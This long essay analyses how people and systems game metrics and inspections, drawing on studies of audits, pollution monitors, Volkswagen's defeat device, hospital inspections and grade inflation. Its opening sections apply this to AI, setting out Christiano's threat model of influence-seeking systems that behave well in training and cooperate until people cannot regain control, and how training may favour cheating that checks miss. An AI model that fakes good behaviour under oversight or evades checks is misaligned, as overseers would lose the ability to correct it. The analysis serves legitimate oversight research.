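Thomas and Uminsky focus mainly on systems that mix human and algorithmic behavior. Their cases include people who buy fake reviews to fool ranking algorithms, and employees of the American bank Wells Fargo who opened 3.5 million fraudulent accounts under intense sales pressure. Victims of such gaming can often discover it, for example by finding an account they never opened. Their advice therefore suits systems that recommend videos or grade essays, but it offers less protection if the people affected also see only reassuring evidence.

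### Conditions that hold for people

Institutions depend on several facts about people that may not be true of AI, including their limited cleverness. A manager can imagine what an employee might try, but may not be able to do this for a system that reasons better than the manager. Christiano argues that attempts to suppress influence-seeking systems work only while the people or programs doing the suppressing can outthink those systems. However, checking an answer can be much easier than finding it. Few people can factor 3,599 in their heads, but most people can confirm with a pencil that it equals 59 × 61. Less capable judges can therefore still supervise some kinds of work, but not advice whose quality nobody can confirm.

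Metric gaming with AI may also become a problem before AI systems can outthink people, because work that takes little effort can be enough to game a metric. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026), a paper on metrics for research software, warns that AI assistance plausibly makes it easier to produce superficial tests and useless documentation that looks complete. Metrics that worked when such material took effort to produce would need to be validated again.

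Training can discourage cheating roughly as fear of penalties does, because it makes a behavior rarer when that behavior lowers the average reward. The condition for deterring a cheat, pF > g, still applies, so the expected penalty must exceed the gain from cheating, and designers can set a large penalty without bankrupting anyone. But if the checks catch only clumsy cheating, training may favor the kind they miss, and once training ends, penalties no longer change the system. Hiding the weights on the indicators is less promising. Ederer and colleagues found that hidden weights led managers to balance their effort only when the managers disliked risk, whereas a system trained to maximize average reward is indifferent to risk. Designers might build in some caution, for example by rewarding the square root of the score.

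Professional norms are harder to reproduce. Training might give an AI system something like a surgeon's wish to do good work, but evaluators mostly see its behavior, and Christiano points out that a system seeking influence would also behave well in training in order to gain it. He thinks it very plausible that such systems would appear by default. But he is somewhat reassured that training changes systems gradually, so they may acquire roughly the right behavior before they are sophisticated enough to fake it.

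Reputation restrains a firm only while its future profits are worth more than what it would gain by breaking a promise. An AI system with no aims beyond its current task has no future gains to lose, although its developer does. A system with longer-term aims might cooperate for as long as doing so serves those aims, which matches Christiano's description of influence-seeking systems that make themselves useful until people can no longer recover control. On the other hand, overseers who catch one copy cheating learn something about all the others, and they can withdraw every copy at once.

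People also adapt slowly, which gives regulators time to notice a trick and change the rule. Training can find a trick much faster, but overseers can pause training, and the theorem on regular reviews requires only that the system not outpace the people who review it. But Christiano expects that states which "really put on the brakes" would quickly fall behind others economically and militarily.

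## Whether added indicators fail independently of one another

The earlier estimate that five checks let through only about 3 percent of false claims assumes that the checks fail independently, but measures of the same goal often fail together. A pupil who is ill in exam week does badly on every paper, and a hospital that miscounts its patients distorts every rate it calculates from that count. Statisticians call this kind of shared error a common-mode error, and averaging the indicators doesn't remove it.

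### How correlated errors weaken an average

Suppose an evaluator averages J indicators. Each one equals the true goal plus an error, all the errors have the same variance σ², and the errors of any two indicators have an average correlation of ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, start from the variance of the average's error:

variance of the mean error = σ²(1/J + ρ(J − 1)/J)

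The first term shrinks toward zero as the evaluator adds indicators. The second grows toward ρ. Dividing σ² by the whole expression gives the effective number of indicators, which is how many independent ones would be equally precise:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.3, ten indicators are worth 2.7 independent ones, a hundred are worth 3.3, and no number is worth more than 1/0.3, or about 3.33. Finding indicators with more varied weaknesses helps far more than adding similar ones, since ten with ρ = 0.1 are worth 5.3. Survey designers use the same correction, because thirty people from one village tell them less about a country than thirty people from all over it.

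The correlation in the formula is between errors, not scores. Two good exams may have similar scores because both measure what pupils know, even if their errors are independent.

### Why disagreement can't reveal a shared error

An evaluator might hope to spot trouble by watching for indicators that disagree. This works for errors peculiar to one indicator. If all the indicators have the same average error, the expected spread of their scores around their own mean is

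disagreement = σ²(1 − ρ)(J − 1)/J

The table compares two sets of ten indicators.

| | Variance of one indicator's error | Correlation of errors | Disagreement | Variance of the mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Set A | 0.1 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| Set B | 1 | 0.9 | 0.09 | 0.91 |

An evaluator who sees only the scores finds the same mild disagreement in both sets, although the average of set B has 91 times the error variance. Collecting more scores does not help. If every measure of writing ability gives long essays one point too many, the scores are exactly what they would be if long essays really were one point better and the measures were unbiased. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that the same scores always fit many different combinations of true quality and shared error, so no calculation on the scores alone can separate the two.

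The evaluator therefore needs an anchor, meaning outside evidence of the true goal, such as a careful reading of a sample of essays by people who had no part in the scoring. But the anchor's own errors look like errors the indicators share. If the anchor's error has a variance of 0.5, the average error of ten indicators with σ = 1 and ρ = 0.3 will appear to have a variance of 0.87 instead of 0.37. Two anchors solve the problem if their errors are unrelated to each other and to those of the indicators. The evaluator measures the indicators' errors against each anchor separately and calculates the covariance between the two sets of results, which cancels out the anchors' own errors on average.

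In a small audit, Afrin and Shihab found that four AI judges were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. They measured the judges' errors against another AI model, so some of the apparent overlap in errors may have come from that model's mistakes.

### What a search does to the remaining error

Averaging may leave an error that seems tolerable, but gaming selects for errors. Suppose someone tries K options and submits whichever gets the highest average score. That option tends to be one the indicators overrate. If the errors follow a bell curve or have tails no heavier than one, Afrin and Shihab show that the expected overrating is at most

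√(2v log K)

plus any constant bias that applies to every option. Here v bounds the variance of the mean error (for a bell curve it can be the variance itself), and log is the natural logarithm. The next table sets σ = 1, so the last two columns are in standard deviations of a single indicator's error.

| Indicators | v | Bound for K = 16 | Bound for K = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.4 | 5.3 |
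| 10, independent | 0.10 | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| 10, ρ = 0.3 | 0.37 | 1.4 | 3.2 |
| 100, ρ = 0.3 | 0.307 | 1.3 | 2.9 |

The bound grows slowly with the number of tries. Going from sixteen tries to a million little more than doubles it for ten correlated indicators. But the evaluator can't offset that increase by adding more indicators of the same kind. Keeping the bound at 1.4 against a million tries would require v to fall to about 0.07, and at ρ = 0.3 it can never fall below 0.3. Fourteen independent indicators would be enough to keep the bound at 1.4.

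These figures are upper limits. For ten correlated indicators with bell-curve errors, the largest mean error averages about 1.1 among sixteen independent options and about 3.0 among a million. The bound's more serious weakness is its assumption about the tails of the error distribution. The bound does not hold if a rare kind of answer fools every indicator badly, as the fake diamond fools every camera. It also fails if the searcher learns from earlier scores where the shared errors lie and searches there, unless the errors there still satisfy the same assumption.

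### What a bank did with its scorecard

The formulas apply when an evaluator uses the indicators as intended. Ittner, Larcker and Meyer (2003) followed a bonus plan over several years at a large international retail bank, where supervisors used their judgment to weigh scorecard measures. According to Martin's summary of the study, supervisors ignored some of the measures, considered factors not on the scorecard, and changed the criteria from one period to the next. Employees complained of favoritism, and the bank eventually abandoned the scorecard.

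According to economic theory, the nonfinancial measures that best predict later financial results should get more weight. The bank's supervisors did not do this. They gave more weight to financial measures than to other measures, and more to measures with a target than to those without one.

Uneven weights can undo much of the benefit of a portfolio. Suppose ten indicators have independent errors, and a supervisor gives one 70 percent of the weight and splits the rest equally among the other nine. The weighted average is only about as precise as an equal average of two indicators, because 1/(0.7² + 9 × 0.033²) is about 2. Employees who learn which measure dominates can also concentrate on it, much as they would if it were the only one.

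Meyer's *Rethinking Performance Measurement* reports that profitability, market share, customer satisfaction and operating efficiency are only weakly correlated across firms, and sometimes negatively. Meyer agrees with Kaplan and Norton that this is a reason to track all of them, since each provides information the others lack. But to award bonuses, a firm has to judge who did better overall. If it combines the measures by formula, people will game the formula. If supervisors combine them by judgment, people won't understand how their results affect their pay. Weak correlation also suggests that the measures may not all reflect the same goal, whereas the effective-number formula assumes they are imperfect readings of one goal.

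The study covers only one bank, and complaints of favoritism don't prove that supervisors had favorites. It does show that far fewer measures may count in practice than a scorecard lists.

### Why evaluators neglect unique measures

An experiment suggests that evaluators might disregard some of a scorecard's measures even without favoritism. Kaplan and Norton encouraged each business unit to choose measures that fit its own strategy. Lipe and Salterio (2000), in *The Balanced Scorecard*, tested how superiors use such measures alongside ones common to several units. According to Taylor (2004), the researchers gave 58 MBA students scorecards for two divisions of a clothing company, along with each division's strategy and a target for every measure. They varied whether a division did well on the measures it shared with the other division or on its unique ones. Good results on the common measures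 raised the students' evaluations of the divisions' managers, but good results on the unique measures had no similar effect.

Measures common to all divisions are often financial, because every division has a profit margin but only some have, say, a design team whose work needs its own measure. Evaluators who neglect the unique measures therefore tend to rely on the financial results that the scorecard was meant to supplement.

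The habit of favoring measures that both divisions share is partly reasonable. If a recession lowers sales in both divisions, a superior who compares them can cancel out its effect, whereas a poor result on a measure unique to one division may reflect bad luck that no other measure reveals. Errors shared by the divisions make them easier to compare, although errors shared by several indicators make their average less accurate.

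Rich (2007), in *Interpreting the balanced scorecard*, ran an experiment with experienced managers, who may behave differently from MBA students. The managers weighted the measures unequally and were unlikely to use all of them, and their decisions did not always reflect the factors they had called important at the start. The number of measures probably adds to the problem. Meyer reports that large firms commonly have 50 to 60 top-level measures, and that one firm had 90.

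The bias is not universal, since other researchers have found evaluators who used both kinds of measure. A later paper with the same main title as Lipe and Salterio's, *The Balanced Scorecard*, describes two experiments on when the bias occurs. Managers who received information about the strategy still favored common measures when only some measures were linked to it.

### American teacher evaluation

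American schools tried evaluating teachers with multiple measures nationwide. Before 2009, most teacher evaluations were infrequent and perfunctory, and nearly every teacher passed. The Obama administration then offered states $4.35 billion in competitive grants that favored tougher systems, and between 2009 and 2017, 44 states and Washington, DC, adopted major reforms. The new systems typically combined a principal's classroom observations, scored on a rubric, with a measure of growth in students' test scores. Observations could in principle cover the curiosity and creative thinking that tests leave out.

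Bleiberg, Brunner and colleagues (2023), in *Taking Teacher Evaluation to Scale*, compared changes in pupils' results in states that had adopted the reforms with changes in states that had not yet done so. On average they found no effect on mathematics or English scores. Their estimates were precise enough to rule out a gain in mathematics as small as 0.015 standard deviations, which would move a pupil at the 50th percentile up by less than one percentile point. They also ruled out gains of one percentage point in high school graduation and college enrollment. They roughly estimated that the evaluations cost public schools $2 billion a year.

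*Improving Teaching Effectiveness* (Stecher, Holtzman and colleagues, 2018) evaluated a program that the Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation designed and paid for in three school districts and four groups of charter schools (publicly funded schools that private organizations run). Every site trained its observers, combined observation scores with test growth, and used the composite to varying degrees in decisions about hiring, tenure and pay. By 2014–15, pupils' achievement and dropout rates were, with minor exceptions, not dramatically better than at similar sites outside the program. Stecher and colleagues list several possible reasons, including incomplete implementation, too little time, a flawed theory, and state policy changes during the trial that may have brought some of the same practices to the comparison sites.

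One likely reason is that the ratings barely separated weak teachers from the rest. Kraft and Gilmour (2017), in *Revisiting The Widget Effect*, collected ratings from 24 states with reformed systems. In the vast majority of these states, fewer than 1 percent of teachers received the lowest rating, Unsatisfactory. The share rated below Proficient ranged from 0.7 to 28.7 percent. Education Week (2016), reporting on an earlier version of the study, named New Mexico as the major outlier, with more than a quarter of its teachers below the standard. The share rated above Proficient varied much more, from 6 to 62 percent.

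An indicator that gives almost everyone the same score adds almost nothing to a composite. Suppose a state weights observation and test growth equally, each scored from 1 to 4, and principals give 95 percent of teachers a 3 for observation. Those teachers' ranking relative to one another then depends entirely on test growth. Most teachers who want a higher rating therefore face nearly the same incentive as they would with tests alone. Meyer sees a similar problem in firms, where measures lose variance with use and so stop distinguishing good performance from bad.

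The null result applies to a package of changes, so it can't show whether the measures shared errors or whether a second measure reduced teaching to the test. Bleiberg and colleagues also blame political opposition, limited capacity in schools and the failure to raise pay in return for less job security. They scored each state's system on ten recommended design features and found little sign that states with more of them did better. This counts against the idea that better-designed measures alone would have been enough.

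The reforms may have worked in some places. Bleiberg and colleagues found gains in a few states and districts that observers had called exemplary, but the observers chose them after the fact. According to The Hechinger Report, an earlier version of the study found that the reforms worked very well in about half a dozen states and that scores fell in another half dozen. Chance would produce some gains and some declines.

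### Indicators that share a source

Indicators that look quite different can still depend on one figure or one group of people. The two bank ratios, for example, can each reveal gaming that the other does not. A bank cannot raise its leverage ratio by using a model that cuts its risk weights, and swapping mortgages for riskier loans lowers its risk-weighted ratio.

But a bank's leverage ratio and its risk-weighted capital ratio can both miss the same problem. Suppose a regulator requires a leverage ratio of at least 3 percent and a risk-weighted ratio of at least 8 percent. A bank reports $4 billion of capital and $100 billion of mortgages, but its accounts omit a $2 billion loss on mortgages that borrowers will never repay. Its real capital is $2 billion.

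| | Reported | Real |
|---|---|---|
| Leverage ratio | 4% | 2.0% |
| Risk-weighted ratio (50 percent weight) | 8% | 4.1% |

The bank passes both tests when it should fail them, because both ratios use the same inflated capital figure. A third ratio with capital as the numerator would be wrong too. The market value of the bank's shares could serve as an outside check, although investors often rely on the same accounts.

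The World Bank's *Doing Business* index had a similar weakness. It ranked countries by combining many indicators of how easy it was to run a company, such as the time and cost of registering one. The World Bank discontinued it in 2021, after reviews found irregularities in the data and an outside law firm reported that staff had altered figures under pressure from above. Combining many indicators gave little protection because the same institution controlled all of them. A large composite can even help a manipulator, who can choose the component where a small change will be hardest to notice.

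Ofsted, England's school inspectorate, stopped giving state schools an overall grade in 2024, and in late 2025 it introduced report cards with separate grades for areas such as teaching, behavior and leadership. Parents can now see a weakness that a single grade would have hidden. But one team still awards all the grades on one visit, so a good first impression may raise them all. Ofsted could measure this by sending a second team to a sample of schools. If the first team's grades for teaching and behavior agree much more closely with each other than with the second team's grades for the same areas, the extra grades probably add less information than they seem to.

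### What would settle the question

None of these field cases isolates the effect of the number of indicators, and none estimates how strongly the indicators' errors are correlated. A school system could do both. It could randomly assign schools to bonuses based on one, three or ten indicators, with the same total money at stake in each group. It would also need at least two measures that do not affect the bonus, preferably of different kinds, such as an exam set by outsiders and pupils' results at their next school. If the rewarded scores rose by the same amount in every group but the unrewarded measures improved more with ten indicators, the extra indicators would have made the gains more genuine.

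The system should estimate the correlation between the indicators' errors before the bonuses begin and again a few years later. If teachers found a trick that worked on most of ten indicators and the correlation rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the effective number of independent indicators would fall from 5.3 to 1.8. A calculation from the original data would then badly overstate the protection.

A guaranteed limit on what a search could exploit would require far more data than an estimate. Afrin and Shihab tried to derive such a limit from an estimated error variance, without assuming that the errors follow a bell curve. With 80 pairs of AI answers, the limit was too loose to be informative, and they calculate that a useful one would take about 100,000 pairs. Few school systems have that many schools, so their evaluators would have to make stronger assumptions about the errors or settle for a rough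 estimate.

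## Whether unannounced and random inspection changes behavior

Random inspection should deter cheating if people weigh the chance and size of a penalty against the gain. Researchers have tested this on road builders, mayors, factories and hospitals. The most informative studies use measurements that the inspected party can't influence, such as satellite readings or samples dug from a road, because inspectors can't report what happens while they are away.

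### Certain audits of Indonesian village roads

Olken (2007), in *Monitoring Corruption*, studied 608 villages on Java that were about to surface dirt roads with sand, rock and gravel. A typical village received about $8,800 from a national program, more than its ordinary yearly budget, and an elected team bought the materials and hired the workers. Normally a project had about a 4 percent chance of a government audit. In areas that Olken chose at random, villages learned before work began that auditors would certainly come and would read their findings aloud at a public meeting.

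Olken measured theft as missing spending, the gap between what a village claimed to have spent on its road and an estimate of what the road actually cost. To make the estimate, engineers dug ten holes at random spots in each road to gauge how much material it contained, and surveyors asked suppliers about prices and workers about wages. Some sand always blows off the trucks, so Olken built four short test roads to learn how much material a project loses without theft.

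| Spending examined | Missing in other villages | Missing in villages sure of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Road (main materials and unskilled labor) | 27.7% | 19.2% |
| Road plus extras such as culverts and walls | 29.1% | 19.9% |
| Road materials only | 24.0% | 16.2% |
| Unskilled labor on the road only | 31.2% | 23.1% |

The audits cut missing spending by nearly a third. For the road alone, the estimated reduction ranges from 4.8 to 8.5 percentage points depending on the statistical controls, and the lowest estimate is not distinguishable from zero. With the extras included, the estimate stays near 9 points.

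The improvement seems to have come from the threat of an audit. The engineers finished measuring before the final audits, and villages that also had an audit during construction did no better than the rest. But every village in the audit group knew the auditors were coming, so the experiment tests the effect of a higher chance of inspection, not of surprise.

Even when an audit was certain, almost a fifth of the money went missing, partly because an audit does not guarantee a punishment. Auditors found problems in 90 percent of the villages, but usually procedural ones. Half of the villages had kept the daily expense ledger incorrectly, and 17 percent lacked some receipts. Hardly any of the findings would have supported a prosecution. Bribery of the auditors does not fully explain this, since the engineers also measured more missing money in the villages that the auditors scored worse on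 administration. Village heads who faced an election within two years had more to lose from a bad report, and Olken estimates that audits cut missing spending in their villages to about 6 percent.

Some of the corruption may have changed form. Auditors checked the accounts and the road but not who got the jobs. In audited villages, relatives of the project head were 14 percentage points more likely to do paid work on the road; the average for all households was 30 percent. Olken leans toward nepotism as the explanation but does not claim to have proved it, and relatives may instead be more reliable workers.

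Each audit cost $335 and reduced theft by about $468. Olken suggests that an audit chance of 25 or 50 percent might achieve most of the benefit, in which case auditing every project would be a poor use of auditors' time.

### Brazil's audit lottery

Brazil's program is closer to textbook random inspection. Since 2003 the federal comptroller's office has drawn municipalities in public lotteries and sent 10 to 15 auditors to each one for a week or two to examine how it spent federal money. The chance of selection in any one lottery averages 1.3 percent. Over a mayor's term it has ranged by state from 8.6 percent in Minas Gerais to 26.4 percent in Rio de Janeiro. Mayors can't work out the odds in advance because the number of lotteries depends partly on the federal budget. There were seven in some years and one in others.

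The lottery picked some municipalities more than once, so *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?* (Avis, Ferraz and Finan, 2018) could compare municipalities that had been audited before with those audited for the first time, using audits from 2006 to 2013. The two groups differed only by chance in the earlier draws. Municipalities with an earlier audit had about 8 percent less corruption, measured by the number of irregularities that auditors classified as moderate or severe. In municipalities with local media, corruption also fell by 7.5 percent for each additional neighbor that had been audited.

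The 8 percent reduction is modest, but it lasted beyond the audit, even though the rules then exempted the municipality for several lotteries. Avis and colleagues think mayors learned from the experience. A mayor who is unsure how often lotteries will happen is likely to raise his estimate of the risk after watching auditors go through the books. An audit also made later legal action, such as a police crackdown or a conviction, 20 percent more likely.

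Avis and colleagues fitted a model of mayors' decisions to these results and estimated that fear of legal costs explains 72 percent of the fall in corruption. In their simulations, raising legal costs by 10 percent reduced corruption by about 9.8 percent. Raising the chance of an audit by 10 percent reduced it by 14.6 percent among first-term mayors and 9.3 percent among second-term mayors, who can't run again. The chance of an audit and the size of the penalty therefore matter about equally for second-term mayors, roughly as expected if mayors respond to the product of the two. This result comes from the fitted model, and no trial varied the penalties.

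The corruption figures in this study come from the auditors, so a mayor who had learned to hide theft would look honest. Avis and colleagues tested whether mayors had become better at hiding corruption and found no evidence that they had.

In a 2009 experiment, Brazil's comptroller's office told 120 municipalities that it would audit 30 of them a year later. The warning raised the audit risk by about 20 percentage points, and the share of local purchasing with waste or corruption fell by about 20 percent. In Puerto Rico, where politicians could anticipate the audits, reports released just before an election reduced corruption briefly, but the effect faded over later rounds. The contrast is consistent with the case for unpredictable audits, but Brazil and Puerto Rico differ in too many other ways for it to establish that unpredictability made the difference.

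### Random or chosen targets in Gujarat

Choosing inspection sites at random can waste visits on places where little is wrong. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) reports an experiment with 960 industrial plants, run with the pollution regulator of the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally the regulator decides which plants to visit. For a randomly selected group of plants, the researchers doubled the inspection rate and required the regulator to assign the extra visits at random. These plants were more than twice as likely as the others to be inspected and cited for violating pollution standards, but their compliance rose only slightly.

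The regulator's penalties help explain why. In the 2014 version of the paper, Duflo and colleagues analyzed 10,000 dealings between plants and the regulator and found that the costs of regulation fell mostly on extreme polluters. Ordinary violators faced penalties close to zero, so doubling their chance of inspection would do little to deter them. The average inspection cost a plant in the experimental group about half as much as one in the comparison group, because random visits were less likely to reach an extreme polluter.

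When the regulator chose which plants to visit, it inspected half of them less than once a year but might inspect those it expected to pollute most ten times a year. Duflo and colleagues estimate that these visits reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random visits would have. If ten of a district's 100 plants pollute enough to be fined, ten random visits will reach one of them on average, while ten visits by an official whose guesses are right 30 percent of the time will reach three.

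This evidence supports choosing targets but not announcing visits, since a plant that expects ten visits a year may still not know the dates. Targeting also depends on the inspectors' knowledge and honesty, and Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator knew rather little about how much each plant polluted. If plants are chosen by a properly run lottery, nobody can bribe an official to leave one out, and random visits can find polluters that the regulator does not suspect. A regulator could reasonably aim most inspections at suspected polluters and choose the rest at random.

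### When the polluter has the calendar

American counties that exceed the legal limit for airborne particles face stricter rules for their factories and can lose highway funding. Many monitors need staff to collect and analyze filters by hand, so the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lets them run only every sixth day, on dates it publishes a year ahead.

*Unwatched Pollution* (Zou, 2021) used a satellite that passes over each place daily to compare pollution on monitored and unmonitored days. Near 1,193 monitoring sites between 2001 and 2013, particle pollution was 1.6 percent higher on unmonitored days, about the same as the difference between weekdays and weekends. Sites that measured every day had no gap. The gap also closed where monitors shut down, because pollution rose on what would have been monitoring days and changed little on the others. This suggests that polluters had been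 reducing emissions on monitored days, not postponing them until unmonitored days.

The gap in pollution between days that counted toward the annual standard and days that didn't was close to zero when a county's air had recently been clean, but exceeded 7 percent after a month in which pollution had passed the standard. A serious penalty encouraged more gaming because everyone knew in advance which days counted.

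Zou suspects that local governments coordinated some of it. They can issue warnings that ask residents to drive less and use less energy, and they were 10 percent more likely to issue one on a monitored day. Zou estimates that the monitoring schedule influenced about 100 of the 6,232 warnings studied. Large gaps were also more common in counties with many wood-product factories. These factories run at about 60 percent of capacity, so they have room to shift production.

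Random dates might not prevent gaming, because staff have to prepare and collect the filters, and Zou doubts that a schedule drawn up in advance would stay hidden from local polluters. Sampling more often may be more practical. At sites that sampled every third day, the gap was under 0.3 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero, although Zou found signs of gaming at some of them. Daily sampling costs about $41,000 a year per site, compared with $21,000 for sampling every sixth day.

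Continuous measurement leaves no sampling schedule to exploit, but operators can still shut monitors off. Mu, Rubin and Zou (2021), in *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, checked more than 1,300 American monitors for shutdowns that coincided with pollution alerts, and found clusters of suspicious monitors in 14 metropolitan areas. One monitor in Jersey City collected 33 percent fewer samples on alert days.

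In China, *Informed Enforcement* found that new real-time monitors led officials to act against polluting firms more often and target them better, and pollution fell. *Strategic Capture of Monitors* (2026) examines the private companies assigned to run a city's monitoring stations. These companies do not operate in their home cities, a rule that should keep them independent. Cities nevertheless signed contracts with the companies assigned to them, and air pollution dropped noticeably around the signing. The paper's title calls this capture, meaning the city has won over the firm that measures its pollution. Olken warned that villages in Indonesia might similarly learn over time how to bribe their auditors, and suggested rotating the auditors.

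### Surprise visits to hospitals

The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, visits each one without notice every 18 to 36 months and stays for a week, according to AcademyHealth, a health research organization. Barnett, Olenski and Jena (2017) compared patients admitted during these visits with patients admitted in the three weeks before and after. All were on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. The sample included 1,984 hospitals visited between 2008 and 2012, according to Fierce Healthcare's *The upside of surprise Joint Commission surveys*.

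Healthcare Dive reported that 7.03 percent of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent in other weeks, a difference of about one death for every 550 patients. Mortality fell most in major teaching hospitals, from 6.41 to 5.93 percent. After statistical adjustment the difference there was 0.38 percentage points, with a confidence interval from 0.03 to 0.74, so the true effect could be very small. Hospitals admitted about as many patients as usual and kept them about as long, which makes it less likely that they were turning away difficult cases.

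The improvement did not seem to come from the things inspectors check, such as hospital infections. According to Miller, in *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers thought that staff were more vigilant while someone was watching. This result goes against critics of inspection, who often expect staff to polish what the inspector looks at and neglect the rest. But it also means patients got slightly worse care in ordinary weeks, including the weeks just after the inspectors left.

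Although the visits are unannounced, hospitals can predict a good deal about them. If visits fall evenly across the window, a hospital has no chance of another for the first 18 months after its last one. The weekly chance then rises from about 1 in 78 when the window opens to 1 in 4 when four weeks are left. In Becker's Hospital Review, the Joint Commission responded to the study by urging hospitals to treat every week like inspection week, but its schedule gives them little reason to do so in the first year.

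Barnett and colleagues can't tell whether the prospect of a visit improves care all year, because every hospital in the sample faced that prospect. Comparing hospitals with different gaps between visits would help.

### Tests that the subject can recognize

Volkswagen's diesel cars could detect an official emissions test, so the company did not need to know when one would take place. In the laboratory test, a car stands on rollers and follows a fixed pattern of speeds. Volkswagen programmed the cars to recognize this from signals such as a steering wheel that hardly moved, and to run the emission controls fully only then. On the road, the cars gave off far more nitrogen oxides. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by using portable instruments to measure emissions while the cars were being driven, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in September 2015.

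Regulators responded by making the test harder to recognize. The EPA told manufacturers that it would add tests under ordinary driving conditions, without saying what they would be. From 2017 the European Union added a road test with portable instruments to a revised laboratory test. Traffic, hills and weather vary, so software has no fixed pattern to detect. But the rules limit conditions such as temperature, and a manufacturer could design for those limits.

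American state tests tend to keep much the same format and topics from year to year, and schools can face consequences for the results. The National Assessment of Educational Progress tests only samples of pupils, each of whom answers a fraction of the questions, so teachers can hardly prepare a class for it. If pupils have really learned more mathematics, scores on both tests should rise. In Texas and Kentucky in the 1990s, researchers found much larger gains on the state tests than on the national assessment.

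Coaching plausibly explains much of that gap, but the two tests also cover somewhat different material, and pupils may try less hard on a test that doesn't count for them. The comparison can't isolate the effect of hidden content, because the national assessment carries no stakes for schools. Teachers might work much harder to find out what it contains if their bonuses depended on it.

### Why some effects outlast the visit

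The studies differ in whether the evidence is still there when the inspector arrives. A village can't put missing rock back into a finished road the night before an audit, and a mayor can't easily undo last year's purchases. Auditors who examine lasting evidence can announce their visit and still deter theft, as they did in Indonesia. But smoke disperses, and nobody can observe last week's bedside care. Where conduct leaves little trace, a polluter or a hospital can behave well only during the check, so unpredictable or continuous checks are much more useful. Inspectors could sometimes switch to evidence that lasts. For example, reviewing a random sample of patient records from the past year would give hospital staff a reason to provide good care every week, though staff might also start writing better records.

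Researchers still need an experiment that varies randomness and penalties separately. A pollution regulator could inspect all factories equally often but give half of them a month's notice and the other half none. Within each half, some factories would face small fines and others large ones. Sensors would record emissions every day, but their readings would not affect the fines. If notice makes little difference when the fines are large, penalties matter more than surprise. Surprise is essential if the factories with notice clean up only for the visit, however large the fine.

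A second comparison would separate the chance of a fine from its size. One group could face a 5 percent chance of a $20,000 fine and another a 20 percent chance of a $5,000 fine. The expected fine is $1,000 in both groups, so a factory that cares only about the average should behave the same in either. If the second group pollutes less, larger fines are a poor substitute for more inspections. The trial should last several rounds, because in Puerto Rico the first round of audits alone would have given too favorable a picture.

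## Whether judgment stays strict under pressure: grade inflation and lenient ratings

Unlike inspectors, who file a report and leave, teachers and supervisors usually have to keep working with the people they rate. A low mark soon causes trouble for the judge, such as a complaint, an awkward meeting or a smaller class next year. Honest marks mostly benefit others, including the employers and admissions officers who rely on them. Judges therefore have a reason to be lenient, giving higher ratings than performance warrants, even when nearly all of them would prefer strict marks across the board.

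### How leniency spreads

Each lenient judge makes it harder for the others to stay strict. Suppose an instructor gets satisfaction worth 2 from grading honestly but loses 0.5 + 4x through complaints and lost enrollment, where x is the share of colleagues who grade leniently. If a fifth of them are lenient, the loss is 1.3 and the instructor stays strict. If half are lenient, the loss is 2.5 and the instructor becomes lenient too, which increases the loss for everyone who is still strict. The tipping point is 37.5 percent. A faculty below it can stay fairly strict for decades, until some shock pushes it past that point and the remaining strict graders become lenient.

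Once everyone is lenient, the penalty for honest grading is 4.5, so appeals to individual conscience achieve little. If most instructors turned strict at the same time, the penalty would fall below 2 and they would have no reason to return to leniency. But if the penalty were 2.5 even among strict colleagues, grades would rise again as soon as a rule enforcing strictness lapsed.

### Twenty years of A's at Harvard

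Amanda Claybaugh, Harvard's dean of undergraduate education, reported in *Re-Centering Academics at Harvard College* (2025) that flat A's rose from 24 percent of all grades at the college in 2005 to 40.3 percent in 2015 and 60.2 percent in 2025. Press accounts differ. CBS News' *Harvard faculty votes to limit number of A's awarded* (2026) puts the 2005 share at 20 percent, and the Los Angeles Times' *At Harvard University, earning straight A's is about to get harder* (2026) describes the 60 percent as grades in the "A range", which would include A-minuses. In Harvard's *A proposal for updating grading policies* (2026), a faculty subcommittee counted letter grades alone and found that two-thirds were flat A's and almost 85 percent were A's or A-minuses.

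Grades this close to the maximum barely distinguish students. In 2025 a student needed an average of 3.989 out of 4 to graduate with highest honors, and the subcommittee noted that eligibility now depended on the fifth decimal place.

About half of the faculty whom Claybaugh's office surveyed said they could not award the grades students had earned, and the rest said they could do so only with difficulty. Faculty compete for students because high enrollment brings teaching jobs for graduate students and helps departments win new posts. Student evaluations of courses became formal and compulsory in 2008, and instructors without tenure fear that low scores will cost them their jobs. That fear is mostly mistaken, since grades predict evaluation scores only weakly and workload does not predict them at all, but instructors act on it. Students also contest their marks. The college had spent about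 a decade reminding faculty that many students were stressed or poorly prepared, and many instructors responded with leniency, especially in the year of remote teaching. Some replaced exams with frequent small assignments, which tend to reward effort more than mastery.

These are the opinions of people the office chose for their experience, and the office wanted reform. The opinions don't establish how much of the rise in grades reflects better work. Grades rose slowly in the early 2010s, faster in the late 2010s and sharply during remote teaching, then leveled off. Either a tipping point or steadily growing pressure would produce a similar curve.

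Publicity alone had some effect. *A's Are Rising at Princeton, With No Changes in Sight* (Cipriano, 2026) reports that Harvard's share of flat A's dropped from 60 to 53 percent in the fall semester after the college urged instructors to curb inflation, when no limit was yet in force.

### The vote for a cap

The subcommittee did not expect such restraint to last, because instructors who graded strictly would lose students to those who did not. It proposed capping A's at 20 percent of a course's undergraduates plus four, with no limit on A-minuses. An instructor could give 24 A's in a lecture course of 100 and six in a seminar of ten, while everyone in a course of five could get an A. The subcommittee estimated that A's would fall to about 34 percent of all grades.

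The faculty approved the cap in May 2026 by 458 votes to 201, and it takes effect in fall 2027, according to Harvard's *Faculty decisively approve grading changes*. They also voted, 498 to 157, to award honors by average percentile rank instead of grade point average. A student who places r-th from the bottom in a class of n gets a percentile rank of

(r − 1)/(n − 1)

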